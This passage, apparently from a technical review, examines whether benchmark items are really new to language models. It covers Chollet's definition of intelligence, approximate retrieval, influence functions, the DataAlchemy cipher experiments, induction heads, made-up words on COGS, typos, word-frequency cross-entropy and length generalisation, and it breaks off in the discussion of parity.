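What is sufficient also varies between learners. A person who already knows about ciphers may learn the shift by three from the single example of CAT becoming FDW, while a program that only stores pairs would learn just that one answer. Comparing texts cannot show what is sufficient for a particular model, so Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on duplicates and measured the effect.

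A harder problem for the criterion is that several training items can be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone. Shifting and then reversing a word is new under the criterion, even if the training data covers both operations thoroughly. If the criterion instead asked whether any set of training items is sufficient, no model could solve a new item without help from the prompt. The model would have only its training data to learn from, so if it solved the item, the whole training set must have been sufficient for that model. The criterion is therefore only useful with a limit on how many training items may be combined, and where to set that limit is a matter of choice.

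### New to the system and new to its developers

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, pointed out in 2019 that a task can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. He was concerned that developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a programmer who knows that a test will use shift ciphers can write a few lines of code that pass it. The program has no training data, so every word in the test is new to it, but the programmer did all the generalising. Chollet argued that measuring how well the system itself generalises requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

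*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarises Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. A final score alone does not measure this. If two models start with similar knowledge and both reach 90% on the enclosed-areas cipher, but one needed five examples and the other 50,000, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

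A task can be new to a language model's developers but not to the model, because the developers have not read most of the training data. A cipher from an old puzzle forum, for example, could be unknown to every engineer at a company and still appear in the data many times. The developers' unfamiliarity with a task is therefore no evidence that the model has not encountered it.

ARC-AGI is Chollet's attempt to apply his definition. People find its puzzles easy, and its designers meant them to resist memorisation and brute-force search. A second version followed after systems using large amounts of computing power beat the first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that this approach may define general intelligence too narrowly, so that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzles.

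The objection applies more strongly to the benchmark than to the definition, which does not mention puzzles. But every benchmark has to use some class of tasks, and once that class is public, developers can prepare for it. Keeping the test items secret does not prevent this, because they still know what kind of item to expect.

### Approximate retrieval

Some researchers think that language models answer apparently new questions by drawing on similar texts from training. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls this approximate retrieval. He regards language models as very large n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. Such a model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of many texts, instead of looking up stored texts as a database does. It can therefore produce a sentence that nobody has written before.

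Kambhampati compares testing a model to asking job applicants why manhole covers are round. The question may once have shown how an applicant reasons, but now it mostly shows who has practised with lists of interview questions. A model can train on far more of these lists than any person could study.

Kambhampati supports this view with tests of planning. In Blocks World, a standard planning problem, the solver has to find a series of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these problems. His group then disguised the names of the actions and objects, which changed only the wording of the problems, and GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with the disguised versions.

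The drop shows that GPT-4 depended on familiar names, but retrieval may not be the reason. Familiar names suggest what each action does, which could also help a solver that reasons. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Kambhampati adds that if further training on planning problems improved a model's plans, the training would only convert planning into retrieval. This makes his view very hard to test, because failures support it and successes after training do not count against it. His standard for "principled reasoning" is also high, since a correct answer found by a shortcut qualifies only if the solver can also establish from first principles that it is correct. Much of what people call reasoning would fail this standard too, and Kambhampati says that memory and problem-solving are hard to tell apart in humans.

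Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind a model's answers. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how its answer changes, but this is far too expensive. They instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving document $x$ slightly more weight in training:

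$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

Here $f$ measures how well the model predicts its answer, $L(x)$ is the loss on the document, and $\nabla$ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move in response to the extra weight. $H$ is too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so they approximated it.

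Ruis et al. (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that required simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, but almost never for the mathematical questions, even when the answer occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

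The documents that influenced answers to mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers.

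This is good evidence against a simple version of the retrieval view, in which a model reproduces answers to similar questions. It doesn't rule out a broader version, in which the model retrieves a method and fills in new numbers. The slope questions were also not new by the criterion of sufficient training items, because a document explaining how to calculate a slope is enough to learn to answer them. The experiment covered only kinds of mathematics on which the models already scored at least 80%, so it doesn't show how they handle an unfamiliar rule.

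### DataAlchemy

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial data so that they would know exactly what each model had encountered. Their environment, DataAlchemy, consists of strings of letters and two operations. F1 is ROT13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each item contains a string and the labels of the operations to perform. Given APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY, note that F2 remains, and answer CCYN.

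Zhao and colleagues compare four levels of novelty. They measure exact match, the percentage of outputs in which all the steps and the answer are correct.

| Grade | Example of training data | Example of test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New combination | F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| Partly unseen operations | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Unseen operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

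The outputs deteriorated less abruptly than these percentages suggest. Edit distance, scaled here from 0 to 1, measures how many characters must change to correct an output. It rose from 0 to 0.13 for new combinations, 0.17 for partly unseen operations and 0.30 for unseen ones.

On the new combinations, the intermediate steps were correct in 100% of cases, but the answer was correct in only 0.01%. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 and tested on F2 followed by F1 showed the opposite pattern, with the answer always correct and the intermediate steps always wrong. The researchers conclude that the models were reproducing the most similar pattern from training instead of applying the operations.

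They also propose a score for how new an item is:

$$\mathcal{T} = \alpha\,n_{\text{letters}} + \beta\,n_{\text{operations}} + \gamma\,c$$

In this formula, $n_{\text{letters}}$ is the number of letters that never occurred at their position in training, $n_{\text{operations}}$ is the number of unseen operations, and $c$ is 1 if the whole sequence of operations is new and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can be any positive numbers, and whether one unseen operation makes an item newer than three unseen letters depends on which are chosen.

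### Objections to the DataAlchemy results

The two 0% results in the table provide almost no information about reasoning. A model trained only on F1 cannot infer that F2 means "move the first letter to the end", because the label could stand for any operation. A person with the same training would also fail.

The result for new combinations is more interesting, but having only two primitives weakens it. Two operations in two steps allow four sequences. With F2 F2 held back, every training item that begins with F2 continues with F1. The training data therefore fits both the intended rule, "perform the operations named", and the rule "after F2, always perform F1". A model that learned the second rule would get the first step of F2 F2 right and the answer wrong, which is what happened. Ten operations would allow 100 two-step sequences. An experimenter could hold back ten of them and still have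 every operation follow several others in training, so the model would have to read the second label.

Even the 0.01% is probably a coincidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two operations have the same effect on a string like ANAN, since both turn it into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. So a model that always performed the wrong second operation would still get about this score.

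ROT13 is also an unfortunate choice because applying it twice returns the original string, so F1 F1 is the same task as copying the input. If a model is trained only on F1 F1, its training data includes ROT13 in the intermediate steps, but every final answer is identical to the input string.

The model could reach correct answers with wrong steps because the order of the two operations does not affect the result. ROT13 changes letters regardless of their position, and F2 moves letters regardless of what they are. A model that has only practised F1 followed by F2 can keep using that order when asked for the reverse, and its answers will all be correct. The reverse order was therefore not a new task, because the correct outputs stayed the same. The wrong steps show that the model ignored the labels, but it had no reason to learn what they meant, since they were identical in every training item.

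Zhao and colleagues recognised that the order did not matter and added a third operation, F3, which reverses the string. The order of F2 and F3 does affect the result. A model trained on one order scored 0% on the other, for both the steps and the answers. When they trained models on three of the four sequences of F2 and F3 and tested them on the fourth, 9% to 10% of the answers were correct. If the models had always performed the wrong second operation, about 4% of the answers would still have been correct by coincidence, so there may have been a little real transfer. But adding F3 does not remove the main weakness, because each of these models still learned only two operations and each of these tests still held back one sequence of four.

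The models recovered quickly with further training, and could generally handle unseen sequences once these made up only 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. As a share of all four-letter strings, this would be about 69 examples. Zhao and colleagues regard such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly enlarges what is in-distribution for the model. However, 69 examples cannot supply the answers for hundreds of thousands of other strings. A more natural explanation, at least when the model already knows both operations, is that it learns from the examples which of two possible rules is correct. Under Chollet's definition, learning a rule from so few examples would count in the model's favour.

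### New letters, lengths and formats

The models' exact match score also fell from 100% to 0% when the test strings contained unseen letters or known letters in a new order, such as PALP after training on APPL. Unseen letters are an unfair test of ROT13, because a model cannot learn which letter should replace N if N never occurred as an input in training. F2 moves a letter to the end, which does not require knowing anything about the letter, so the failures with F2 are better evidence of a limitation.

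Models also failed to generalise to new string lengths. After training only on four-letter strings, they scored 100% on four letters and 0% on two, three, five and six. They tended to give four-letter answers; for IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Padding the training inputs with blanks to a fixed length did not help, but packing several strings together and cutting the result into segments did, probably because this exposed the model to a range of lengths.

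The number of steps had a similar effect. Models trained on items with a fixed number of steps did well on items with that number and failed on others. When Zhao and colleagues mixed items with different numbers of steps, increasing the share of one-step items improved one-step accuracy but reduced two-step accuracy.

To test changes in format, they inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the questions at rates from 5% to 30%. Accuracy fell steadily as the rate increased, and insertions lowered it most. Changes to the letters and operation labels lowered accuracy much more than changes to the rest of the prompt. But some of these changes affect the task as well as the format. Deleting one of two operation labels leaves a one-step problem with a different correct answer, so a model trained only on two-step problems also faces a new number of steps.

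### Tests on larger models

The pattern was similar for models of different designs with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, which had answered DataAlchemy questions at random before fine-tuning. Both then scored 100% on the sequences they were trained on and 0% on unseen operations. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither could solve one-step problems, and the best score on three-step problems was 0.26%. Replacing, inserting or deleting 5% of the tokens reduced LLaMA3-8B's score to 32% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct's to 10%.

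These results weaken the objection that only tiny models fail in this way. A pretrained model was trained on far more varied text and still learned a narrow rule from narrow fine-tuning data. But the fine-tuning was also extensive, with 24,000 steps of 128 examples each. These roughly 3 million examples all had the same format, and training on them did not penalise the model for losing other ways of answering.

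The labels F1 and F2 also prevented the pretrained models from using what they might already have known about the operations. ROT13 is a well-known cipher that is widely described on the web. A plain-English request to apply ROT13 to a word and then move the first letter to the end would combine operations that a pretrained model could already know. The experiments with F1 and F2 test whether a model can infer the meaning of two arbitrary labels from data in which their order or number hardly varies. A model that fails this test might still be able to follow the same instructions in words.

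## Test sets with different tokens

Changing the tokens in a test is fair only if a learner can work out from the training data what to do with the new ones. DataAlchemy's ROT13 test with unseen letters did not meet this condition. Copying does, because the correct output for any token is the token itself. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained small models to copy and tested them on sequences with different token frequencies than in training.

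### Copying a repeated segment

Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64 possible tokens. For each sequence, the researchers picked a length between 10 and 19, drew a segment of that many random tokens, and placed two copies of it in the sequence. They filled the other positions with more random tokens. All the tokens came from a power law, a distribution in which a few tokens are common and most are rare. Once a model recognises the start of the second copy, it can predict the rest of that copy exactly. For the filler tokens, its best guess is always the most common token.

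The test sequences had the same structure, but all 64 tokens were equally common and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long. The error was the share of wrong predictions in the second copy, excluding its first few tokens, because a model can't recognise the repeat until some of it has appeared.

Song and colleagues trained transformers on fresh random sequences at every step. A transformer with two layers learned in two phases. At first it learned only which tokens were common, and it always predicted the most common one. This lowered the error on sequences like those in training, but not on the test sequences, where any fixed guess is right one time in 64. After about 2,000 steps, the error dropped abruptly on both kinds of sequence, because the model had learned to copy.

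A one-layer transformer was still in the first phase after 20,000 steps. Its token probabilities followed the power law almost exactly, even on test sequences in which every token was equally common.

### How two attention layers copy

A transformer represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. An attention layer then updates the numbers at each position by adding a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. An attention head is the part of the layer that computes one set of weights, and it "attends to" the positions with large weights. The models in this experiment had one head per layer.

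Suppose a sequence contains A B C, then some filler, then A B. To predict C, a model has to find the earlier B and copy the token after it. In a one-layer model, the position of C holds information only about C, so the model can't identify it as the token that followed B. The model can't rely on a fixed distance either, because the two copies start anywhere from 10 to 53 positions apart.

In the two-layer model, the first head, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. The second head, called an induction head, then attends to positions where this added information matches the current token. When the current token is B, it attends to the position of C and predicts C.

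The match comes down to a product of two matrices. Let $x$ be the embedding of the current token and $y$ the embedding of the token before some earlier position. The first head writes $W_{OV}\,y$ to that position, and the second head compares it with $x$ through its own matrix $W_{QK}$:

$$\text{score} = x^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}\, y$$

During training, the product $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ developed large diagonal values at about the same time as the errors dropped. If the product is roughly a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, the score is about $\lambda\, x^{\top} y$, which is high when $x$ and $y$ represent the same token. This comparison works for rare tokens as well as common ones, so a change in token frequencies should do little harm. The first head also kept attending to the previous token in completely random sequences, as expected if it relies only on position.

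### Memorised segments

In a variant of the experiment, the repeated segments came from a fixed pool instead of being new each time. Models still learned to copy with a pool of 1,000 segments, but needed more training steps with 750. With fewer than about 740, they did not pass the shifted test within 20,000 steps. Some of these models had memorised the pool, particularly when it was small, and made few errors on sequences that used it. An in-distribution test could not have distinguished them from models that had learned to copy.

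The threshold of 740 segments is specific to this setup. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 50 sequences each, a million in total, so each of 740 segments appeared about 1,350 times. Models learned more slowly as the pool shrank from 1,000 segments to 750, so models with pools just below the threshold might have learned to copy with more training.

### Two changes at once

The test changes both the token frequencies and the length of the repeated segment. If a model failed it, the result would not reveal which change was responsible. Two more test sets would separate them:

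| | Segments of 10 to 19 tokens | Segments of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Power-law tokens** | Same distribution as in training | Only the length changes |
| **Uniform tokens** | Only the frequencies change | The test that Song and colleagues used |

Suppose a model's error is 5% on the training distribution, 6% with only the longer segments, 40% with only the uniform tokens and 41% with both. The change in token frequencies then accounts for nearly all of the increase in error. If the errors were instead 5%, 6%, 6% and 40%, each change alone would add little error, and the model would fail only when they were combined.

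The trained two-layer model made fewer errors on the shifted sequences than on the ordinary ones, so a good score on a shifted test may partly reflect easier items. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to the longer segments, which make the repetition more obvious. This is plausible, but the uniform tokens may also have helped. Two random tokens match one time in 64 under a uniform distribution and more often under any other, so uniform tokens give an induction head fewer misleading matches. The shifted sequences also contain less filler. In a sequence of 64 tokens, two segments of 25 leave 14 positions for it, compared with 26 to 44 in training. The four test sets would show whether the token frequencies mattered, but separating the effect of segment length from that of filler would also require longer sequences.

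Even these test sequences lie inside the support of the training distribution, so each could have occurred in training. Every token has some probability under the power law, and a planted repeat of 19 tokens can grow to 25 if the six filler tokens after each copy happen to match. Very few such sequences would have occurred, though. If two random tokens match one time in 40, six pairs in a row match about once in 4 billion, and the model trained on about a million sequences.

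With a fixed pool, by contrast, nearly all the test sequences fall outside the support of the training distribution, because every training sequence contains two copies of a segment from the pool. The rule "copy these 1,000 segments and ignore all other repeats" fits this training data perfectly. The models trained on 1,000 segments nevertheless learned to copy segments in general, so their success depended on the network design and training procedure as well as the data.

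### Symbols in place of names

Song and colleagues also gave unusual tokens to pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to complete "Then, Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to". In the shifted version, the symbols &^ and #$ replaced the names. In another task, the prompt labelled objects as sports, plants or animals, and the shifted version replaced these labels with arbitrary symbols.

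The models did reasonably well on the shifted prompts. The researchers then disabled the 50 heads in each model that behaved most like induction heads. Accuracy on the shifted prompts fell much further than when they disabled 50 random heads, but accuracy on the ordinary prompts barely changed.

They suggest that models answer ordinary prompts from memorised facts and need induction heads for unfamiliar ones. This could explain the labelling task, since a model may well have memorised that tennis is a sport. But a model can't use memorised facts to work out who received Anna's basketball. Perhaps other heads that specialise in names can replace the induction heads when the prompt contains real names.

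The use of these symbols is an assumed shift, because the researchers considered the prompts unlikely to occur in the training data but did not search for them. Strings like #$ are common in computer code and censored swear words, but they are probably rare as people's names.

For a more realistic test, Song and colleagues turned 12 questions from GSM8K into templates and filled them with random numbers and symbols, so that a question about pine and maple trees might ask about "$@ trees" and "@$ trees". Llama 3 70B got 96% of these right, compared with 89% on the original benchmark. However, the researchers had chosen questions that a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B, could already answer, so we can learn little about the effect of the symbols from this comparison. A fair comparison would use the same 12 questions with ordinary names.

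Disabling 200 induction heads reduced Llama 3 70B's accuracy to 40% on the symbol questions and 60% on the original ones, while disabling 200 random heads had almost no effect on either. The induction heads therefore matter for ordinary arithmetic questions too, possibly because a model has to copy its intermediate results from one step to the next.

### Real words in tests of new combinations

A word can be rare in a benchmark's training set but very common in a model's pretraining data. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, limits some words to a single training example. For instance, "hedgehog" may appear in training only as the subject of "The hedgehog saw the cat", and the test then uses it as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog".

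This works for a model trained only on the benchmark. But a pretrained model's training data almost certainly contains many sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, so the combination of word and role is not new to the model. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, call this problem uncontrolled lexical exposure.

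They compare it to the wug test, a classic 1958 experiment on children's grammar. A child hears "This is a wug. Now there are two of them. There are two…" and has to finish the sentence. Because the word was made up for the test, answering "wugs" is evidence that the child knows a rule for forming plurals. If the experimenter used "slug", the child could remember having heard "slugs".

The original test was meant to show whether a learner who understands "X saw Y" can also understand "Y saw X" without having encountered it. Pretraining text that contains both provides evidence about the second sentence, even if it includes no logical formulas. One could object that the benchmark still withholds the pairing that matters, because web text contains no translations into these formulas. Kim and colleagues reply that this instead tests whether a model that already knows how "hedgehog" behaves can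 adapt to a new output format.

To measure the effect of lexical exposure, they replaced the restricted words with made-up strings such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw". They tested T5, which Google had pretrained on a public collection of web pages called C4, and searched C4 to confirm that it contained none of the strings. After fine-tuning on COGS, T5 scored 83% on the generalisation test with real words and 64% to 69% with made-up strings.

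In a second version, they added new tokens to T5's vocabulary. A made-up string breaks into familiar pieces whose embeddings T5 has already learned, but a new token starts with an embedding that pretraining never adjusted. The score was 32% when that embedding started with random values and 6% when it started as the average of the existing embeddings. It was also 6% when they instead used spare entries in T5's vocabulary that its training had never used.

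### Made-up words or new combinations

A lower score with made-up words could mean that the model is bad at combining words in new ways, or only that it handles unfamiliar words badly. Kim and colleagues wrote a control test to separate these explanations. It contains new sentences in which each restricted word keeps the role it had in training. If "The bahufowu ate the cake" was in the training set, the control might use "The bahufowu ate the donut". The table compares the control with the part of the generalisation test that puts these words in new roles.

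| Form of the restricted words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97% | 96% |
| Made-up strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New tokens, random embeddings | 79% | 37% |
| New tokens, average or unused embeddings | 38–40% | 7% |

With made-up strings, T5 did no worse when the word had a new role than when it had its familiar one. The made-up strings lowered both scores by about the same amount. The drop from 83% therefore shows that part of the original score depended on familiar vocabulary, but it is not good evidence that T5 had trouble with new combinations.

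T5 scored lowest on short strings that alternated consonants and vowels, which look the most like English words, although the differences between the types of string were small. T5 may have had trouble reproducing strings such as "bahufowu" in its output, where a misspelling would make the formula wrong, but long random strings should then have caused the most errors.

With new tokens given random embeddings, by contrast, T5 handled 79% of the sentences correctly when the token kept its role and only 37% when the role changed. It could produce the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers contained at least one when the role had changed. It had apparently learned to use each token in one position without learning that it could be used like other nouns.

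This could still be a fault of the embedding rather than a general inability to combine words. Pretraining adjusts the embeddings of ordinary nouns over a huge number of sentences, and the rest of the network learns to work with them. A new token's embedding is adjusted only by fine-tuning on one example. The network can fit that example without giving the token an embedding that works like a noun's in other sentences.

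Kim and colleagues also used new tokens with random embeddings to compare small T5 models that had different amounts of pretraining. The model with no pretraining scored 75%, while the fully pretrained one scored 28%. All of the first model's embeddings start out untrained, so untrained embeddings can't be the whole problem. The difficulty seems to come from adding an untrained embedding to a network that has already adapted to trained ones.

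The researchers conclude that generalisation gets worse with more pretraining, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. Scores fell from 75% with no pretraining to 52% with 50 million tokens, then rose to 79% with 100 million and were still 72% with a billion. The full model, which was pretrained on a trillion tokens from a different collection, scored 28%. The gap between familiar and new roles was 48 percentage points for that model and at most 8 for the others.

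The choice between made-up strings and new tokens depends on what the tester wants to know. Strings resemble the unfamiliar names and technical terms that users type, and are closer to the made-up words in experiments on children. New tokens matter to developers who extend a model's vocabulary. Kim and colleagues point out that a system that applied rules to symbols would do about equally well with both, since only the labels differ. T5 is clearly not such a system, but a model could fail this strict standard and still be good at combining the words it knows.

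A sentence that introduces a made-up word also has to give the learner enough information about how the word can be used. "The bahufowu ate the cake" shows that "bahufowu" is a common noun, and English common nouns can usually be objects as well as subjects. "Emma bahufowued" doesn't show whether Emma could bahufowu a cake, so a test that required the answer would be unfair to people too. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that differences of this general kind, in the tasks rather than the models, explain the uneven results on COGS. They contrast a task on which models generally succeed with one on which no current model makes any progress.

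More training examples help when the only novelty is the combination of a familiar word with a familiar structure. When *COGS* raised the number of training examples per restricted word from one to 100, all three models it tested improved significantly on these cases. Pretraining on real words probably has a similar effect, with far more than 100 examples.

### The same substitution on other benchmarks

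Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the substitution of made-up strings on COGS and two other benchmarks, GeoQuery and SCAN. GeoQuery contains human-written questions about geography, and SCAN contains artificial commands such as "turn left after jump twice". Sun and colleagues tested two pretrained models, T5 and BART, and four models without pretraining.

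The made-up strings sharply lowered the accuracy of the pretrained models but not of the models without pretraining, to which "hedgehog" is as new as "bahufowu". The pretrained models' accuracy therefore fell because they lost an advantage gained in pretraining, not because the strings made the benchmarks harder for every model. As with T5 on COGS, the comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from having seen the words in the tested combinations and how much from knowing the words at all.

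The choice of words also affected how the models ranked. Sun and colleagues compared the rankings before and after the substitution using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.54 and 0.69 for GeoQuery and about 0.6 for COGS, but only 0.23 to 0.29 for SCAN. Some of this disagreement is noise, since repeated training runs on the same test gave an average τ of only 0.76. The SCAN values are too low for noise to be the main explanation, so someone using SCAN to choose a model could choose a different one after a change of vocabulary.

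In *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI*, Fu and Frank (2024) used invented data for a similar purpose, to control for leaked data. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another by combining two kinds of inference that the model had learned one after the other. They report that the task remained difficult for Llama models even with this control.

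### Typos

Typos change the tokens but usually not the correct answer. In its toy experiment, *At the Edge of Understanding* trained a model on clean stories, so typos were new to it. The paper then added typos to MMLU questions and tested three larger models on them. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano writes out its reasoning before it answers, and most of that reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. None of the three is among the strongest models of 2026.

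These results mean something different from those of the toy experiment, because web text contains many typos. For a model trained on it, misspelt questions change how often typos appear but aren't a new kind of input. The typos also change how words split into tokens, which they could not do in the toy experiment. A word that was one token may become several short ones when misspelt.

A typo can change the task by turning one word into another. Replacing one letter turns "ethane" into "ethene", a different chemical, and swapping two letters turns "causal" into "casual". Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from questions that the typos made misleading or impossible to answer.

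GPT-4o mini lost 7 percentage points when 5% of the words had typos, but only another 6 when the share rose to 75%. The first drop is oddly large, because if each typo made a question a little harder to understand, 15 times as many should have lowered the score much further. Even a few typos may disrupt the model's recall of answers from copies of MMLU in its training data. The researchers tested this with a version of the benchmark designed to avoid questions found in training data, and the effect was similar but somewhat weaker. Memorisation could explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

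### Word frequencies in ordinary benchmarks

Most benchmarks use ordinary words, so their tokens are hardly ever new to a pretrained model. They can still be more common in one training set than in another. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, examined how much this matters by pretraining models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on different collections of web text and testing them on ten benchmarks. They measured how well the word frequencies of the training text predict those of a benchmark with the cross-entropy

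$$H(P_{\text{eval}}, P_{\text{pre}}) = -\sum_{w} P_{\text{eval}}(w)\,\log P_{\text{pre}}(w),$$

where $P_{\text{eval}}(w)$ is the share of word $w$ in the benchmark and $P_{\text{pre}}(w)$ is its share in the training text. The value is low if the benchmark's common words are also common in the training text. It ignores the order of the words completely.

Each training collection contained about 99.9% of the words in the benchmarks, so the collections differed mainly in how often those words appeared. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the cross-entropy was 11.19 for FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages, and 11.65 for C4. If the logarithms are to base 2, a typical word of the benchmark was about 1.4 times as frequent in FineWeb-Edu. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% after training on FineWeb-Edu and 54.6% after training on the same amount of C4.

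The order was reversed on HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. C4 had the lower cross-entropy there and scored higher, though only by about one percentage point. For the largest model, the collection with the lower cross-entropy gave the higher score on all eight benchmarks that Chung and Kim compared in detail. They conclude that many standard benchmarks are only weakly out-of-distribution.

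The order of the collections on MMLU means little, because the 1.3-billion-parameter models scored between 23% and 26%, about what guessing achieves on four-option questions.

Word frequencies can predict scores without causing them. Educational web pages use the vocabulary of school science because they explain school science, and a model trained on them may do well on ARC Easy because of the explanations. Shuffling all the words in FineWeb-Edu would not change the cross-entropy computed from its word frequencies, but a model trained on the shuffled text would learn almost nothing that could help it answer questions.

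Chung and Kim also found that scores rose when they increased the training text from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens, even though the cross-entropy stayed the same. A 400-million-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu improved from 57.0% to 62.4% on ARC Easy. They take this as evidence that the number of times each word appears in training matters too. But tripling the text also adds facts, examples of grammar and training steps, so the improvement can't be attributed to word counts.

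Cross-entropy did not predict scores on BLiMP, a test in which the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a very similar ungrammatical one. DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy of the three collections but gave a score of only 61%, compared with 80% for C4 and 81% for FineWeb-Edu. Every word in BLiMP occurred in all three collections, and the correct answer depends on how the words fit together. Cross-entropy also did not predict how well a model did in different languages.

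A low cross-entropy is weak evidence that a task is familiar, because common English words can describe a new rule, such as a cipher that shifts each letter by its position in the word. The low values on ordinary English benchmarks do show, however, that these benchmarks test very little generalisation to new vocabulary.

A better test of whether word frequencies affect scores would change the frequencies without adding relevant knowledge. Chung and Kim propose a similar change, replacing part of the training text with synthetic sentences that contain words common in a benchmark but rare in the original text. They suggest it as a way to raise benchmark scores and have not yet reported trying it.

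## Test sets with longer sequences

Length generalisation is success on sequences longer than any in the training data. Testers like length because it is easy to measure. A sequence of 100 tokens is longer than any in a training set that stops at 50, whereas people can disagree about whether a wording is new. It is less clear what a model must do to handle the extra length, because longer sequences can be harder in several unrelated ways.

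### What grows when a problem gets longer

Each row of this table changes one kind of length and keeps another fixed:

| What grows | Shorter | Longer | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | A sum at the start of the prompt | The same sum after 500 other tokens | The sum |
| Sequence | Is the number of 1s in 1101 odd? | Is the number of 1s in 10010001 odd? | Three 1s |
| Reasoning steps | Update a tally at each 1 in 10010001 | Update a tally at each 1 in 11111111 | Eight digits |
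| Pattern | 123456 + 111111 | 155555 + 144445 | The number of digits |
| Nesting depth |()()() | (((()))) | Eight brackets |
| Output | Count from 2 to 5 | Count from 2 to 50 | The length of the question |

Pattern length is the length of the structure that a rule acts on. The sum 123456 + 111111 needs no carrying, so each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in its column. In 155555 + 144445, adding the final digits produces a carry that passes through every column, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of both numbers.

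An ordinary addition test changes most of these at once. Suppose a model trains on three-digit sums and is tested on fifty-digit ones, with one token per character. The question grows from 8 to 102 tokens, and the answer from at most 4 digits to at most 51. Digits with the same place value are 51 positions apart instead of 4, and a chain of carries can cover 50 digits instead of 3. As with Song and colleagues' copying test, we could not tell from a low score which change caused it.

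### Counting, step by step

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers from scratch on several simple tasks and tested them on longer items. In the counting task, the prompt consists of a start marker, two numbers and the symbol ">". The model has to count from the first number to the second and then produce an end marker. Every number is a single token. This program solves the task:

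1. Find the most recent start marker and read the next two numbers as *a* and *b*.
2. Look at the latest token, *x*. If it is ">", output *a*. If it equals *b*, output the end marker.
3. Otherwise, output *x* + 1.

Given the numbers 2 and 5, the program first outputs 2 because the latest token is ">". It then outputs 3, 4 and 5 by adding one each time, and stops because 5 is the second number. The program never uses the length of the count, so it works as well for 100 numbers as for four. A transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on counts of 100.

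The choice of training data made this possible. The counts could begin and end anywhere from 0 to 155, so every step of a long count also occurred in some short one. A short count from 98 to 101, for example, includes the step from 99 to 100. If all the training counts had started at 0 and ended by 50, the model could not have learned which token follows 99. The training counts also varied in length. When Zhou and colleagues made them all equally long, the model did not generalise at all, since a rule such as "stop after 50 numbers" fits that data just as well.

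### Why parity is harder

In the parity task, the model must tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person would go through the digits, starting from "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. For 1101, this gives odd, even, even, odd. Each step depends on the one before. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive steps before it produces a token.

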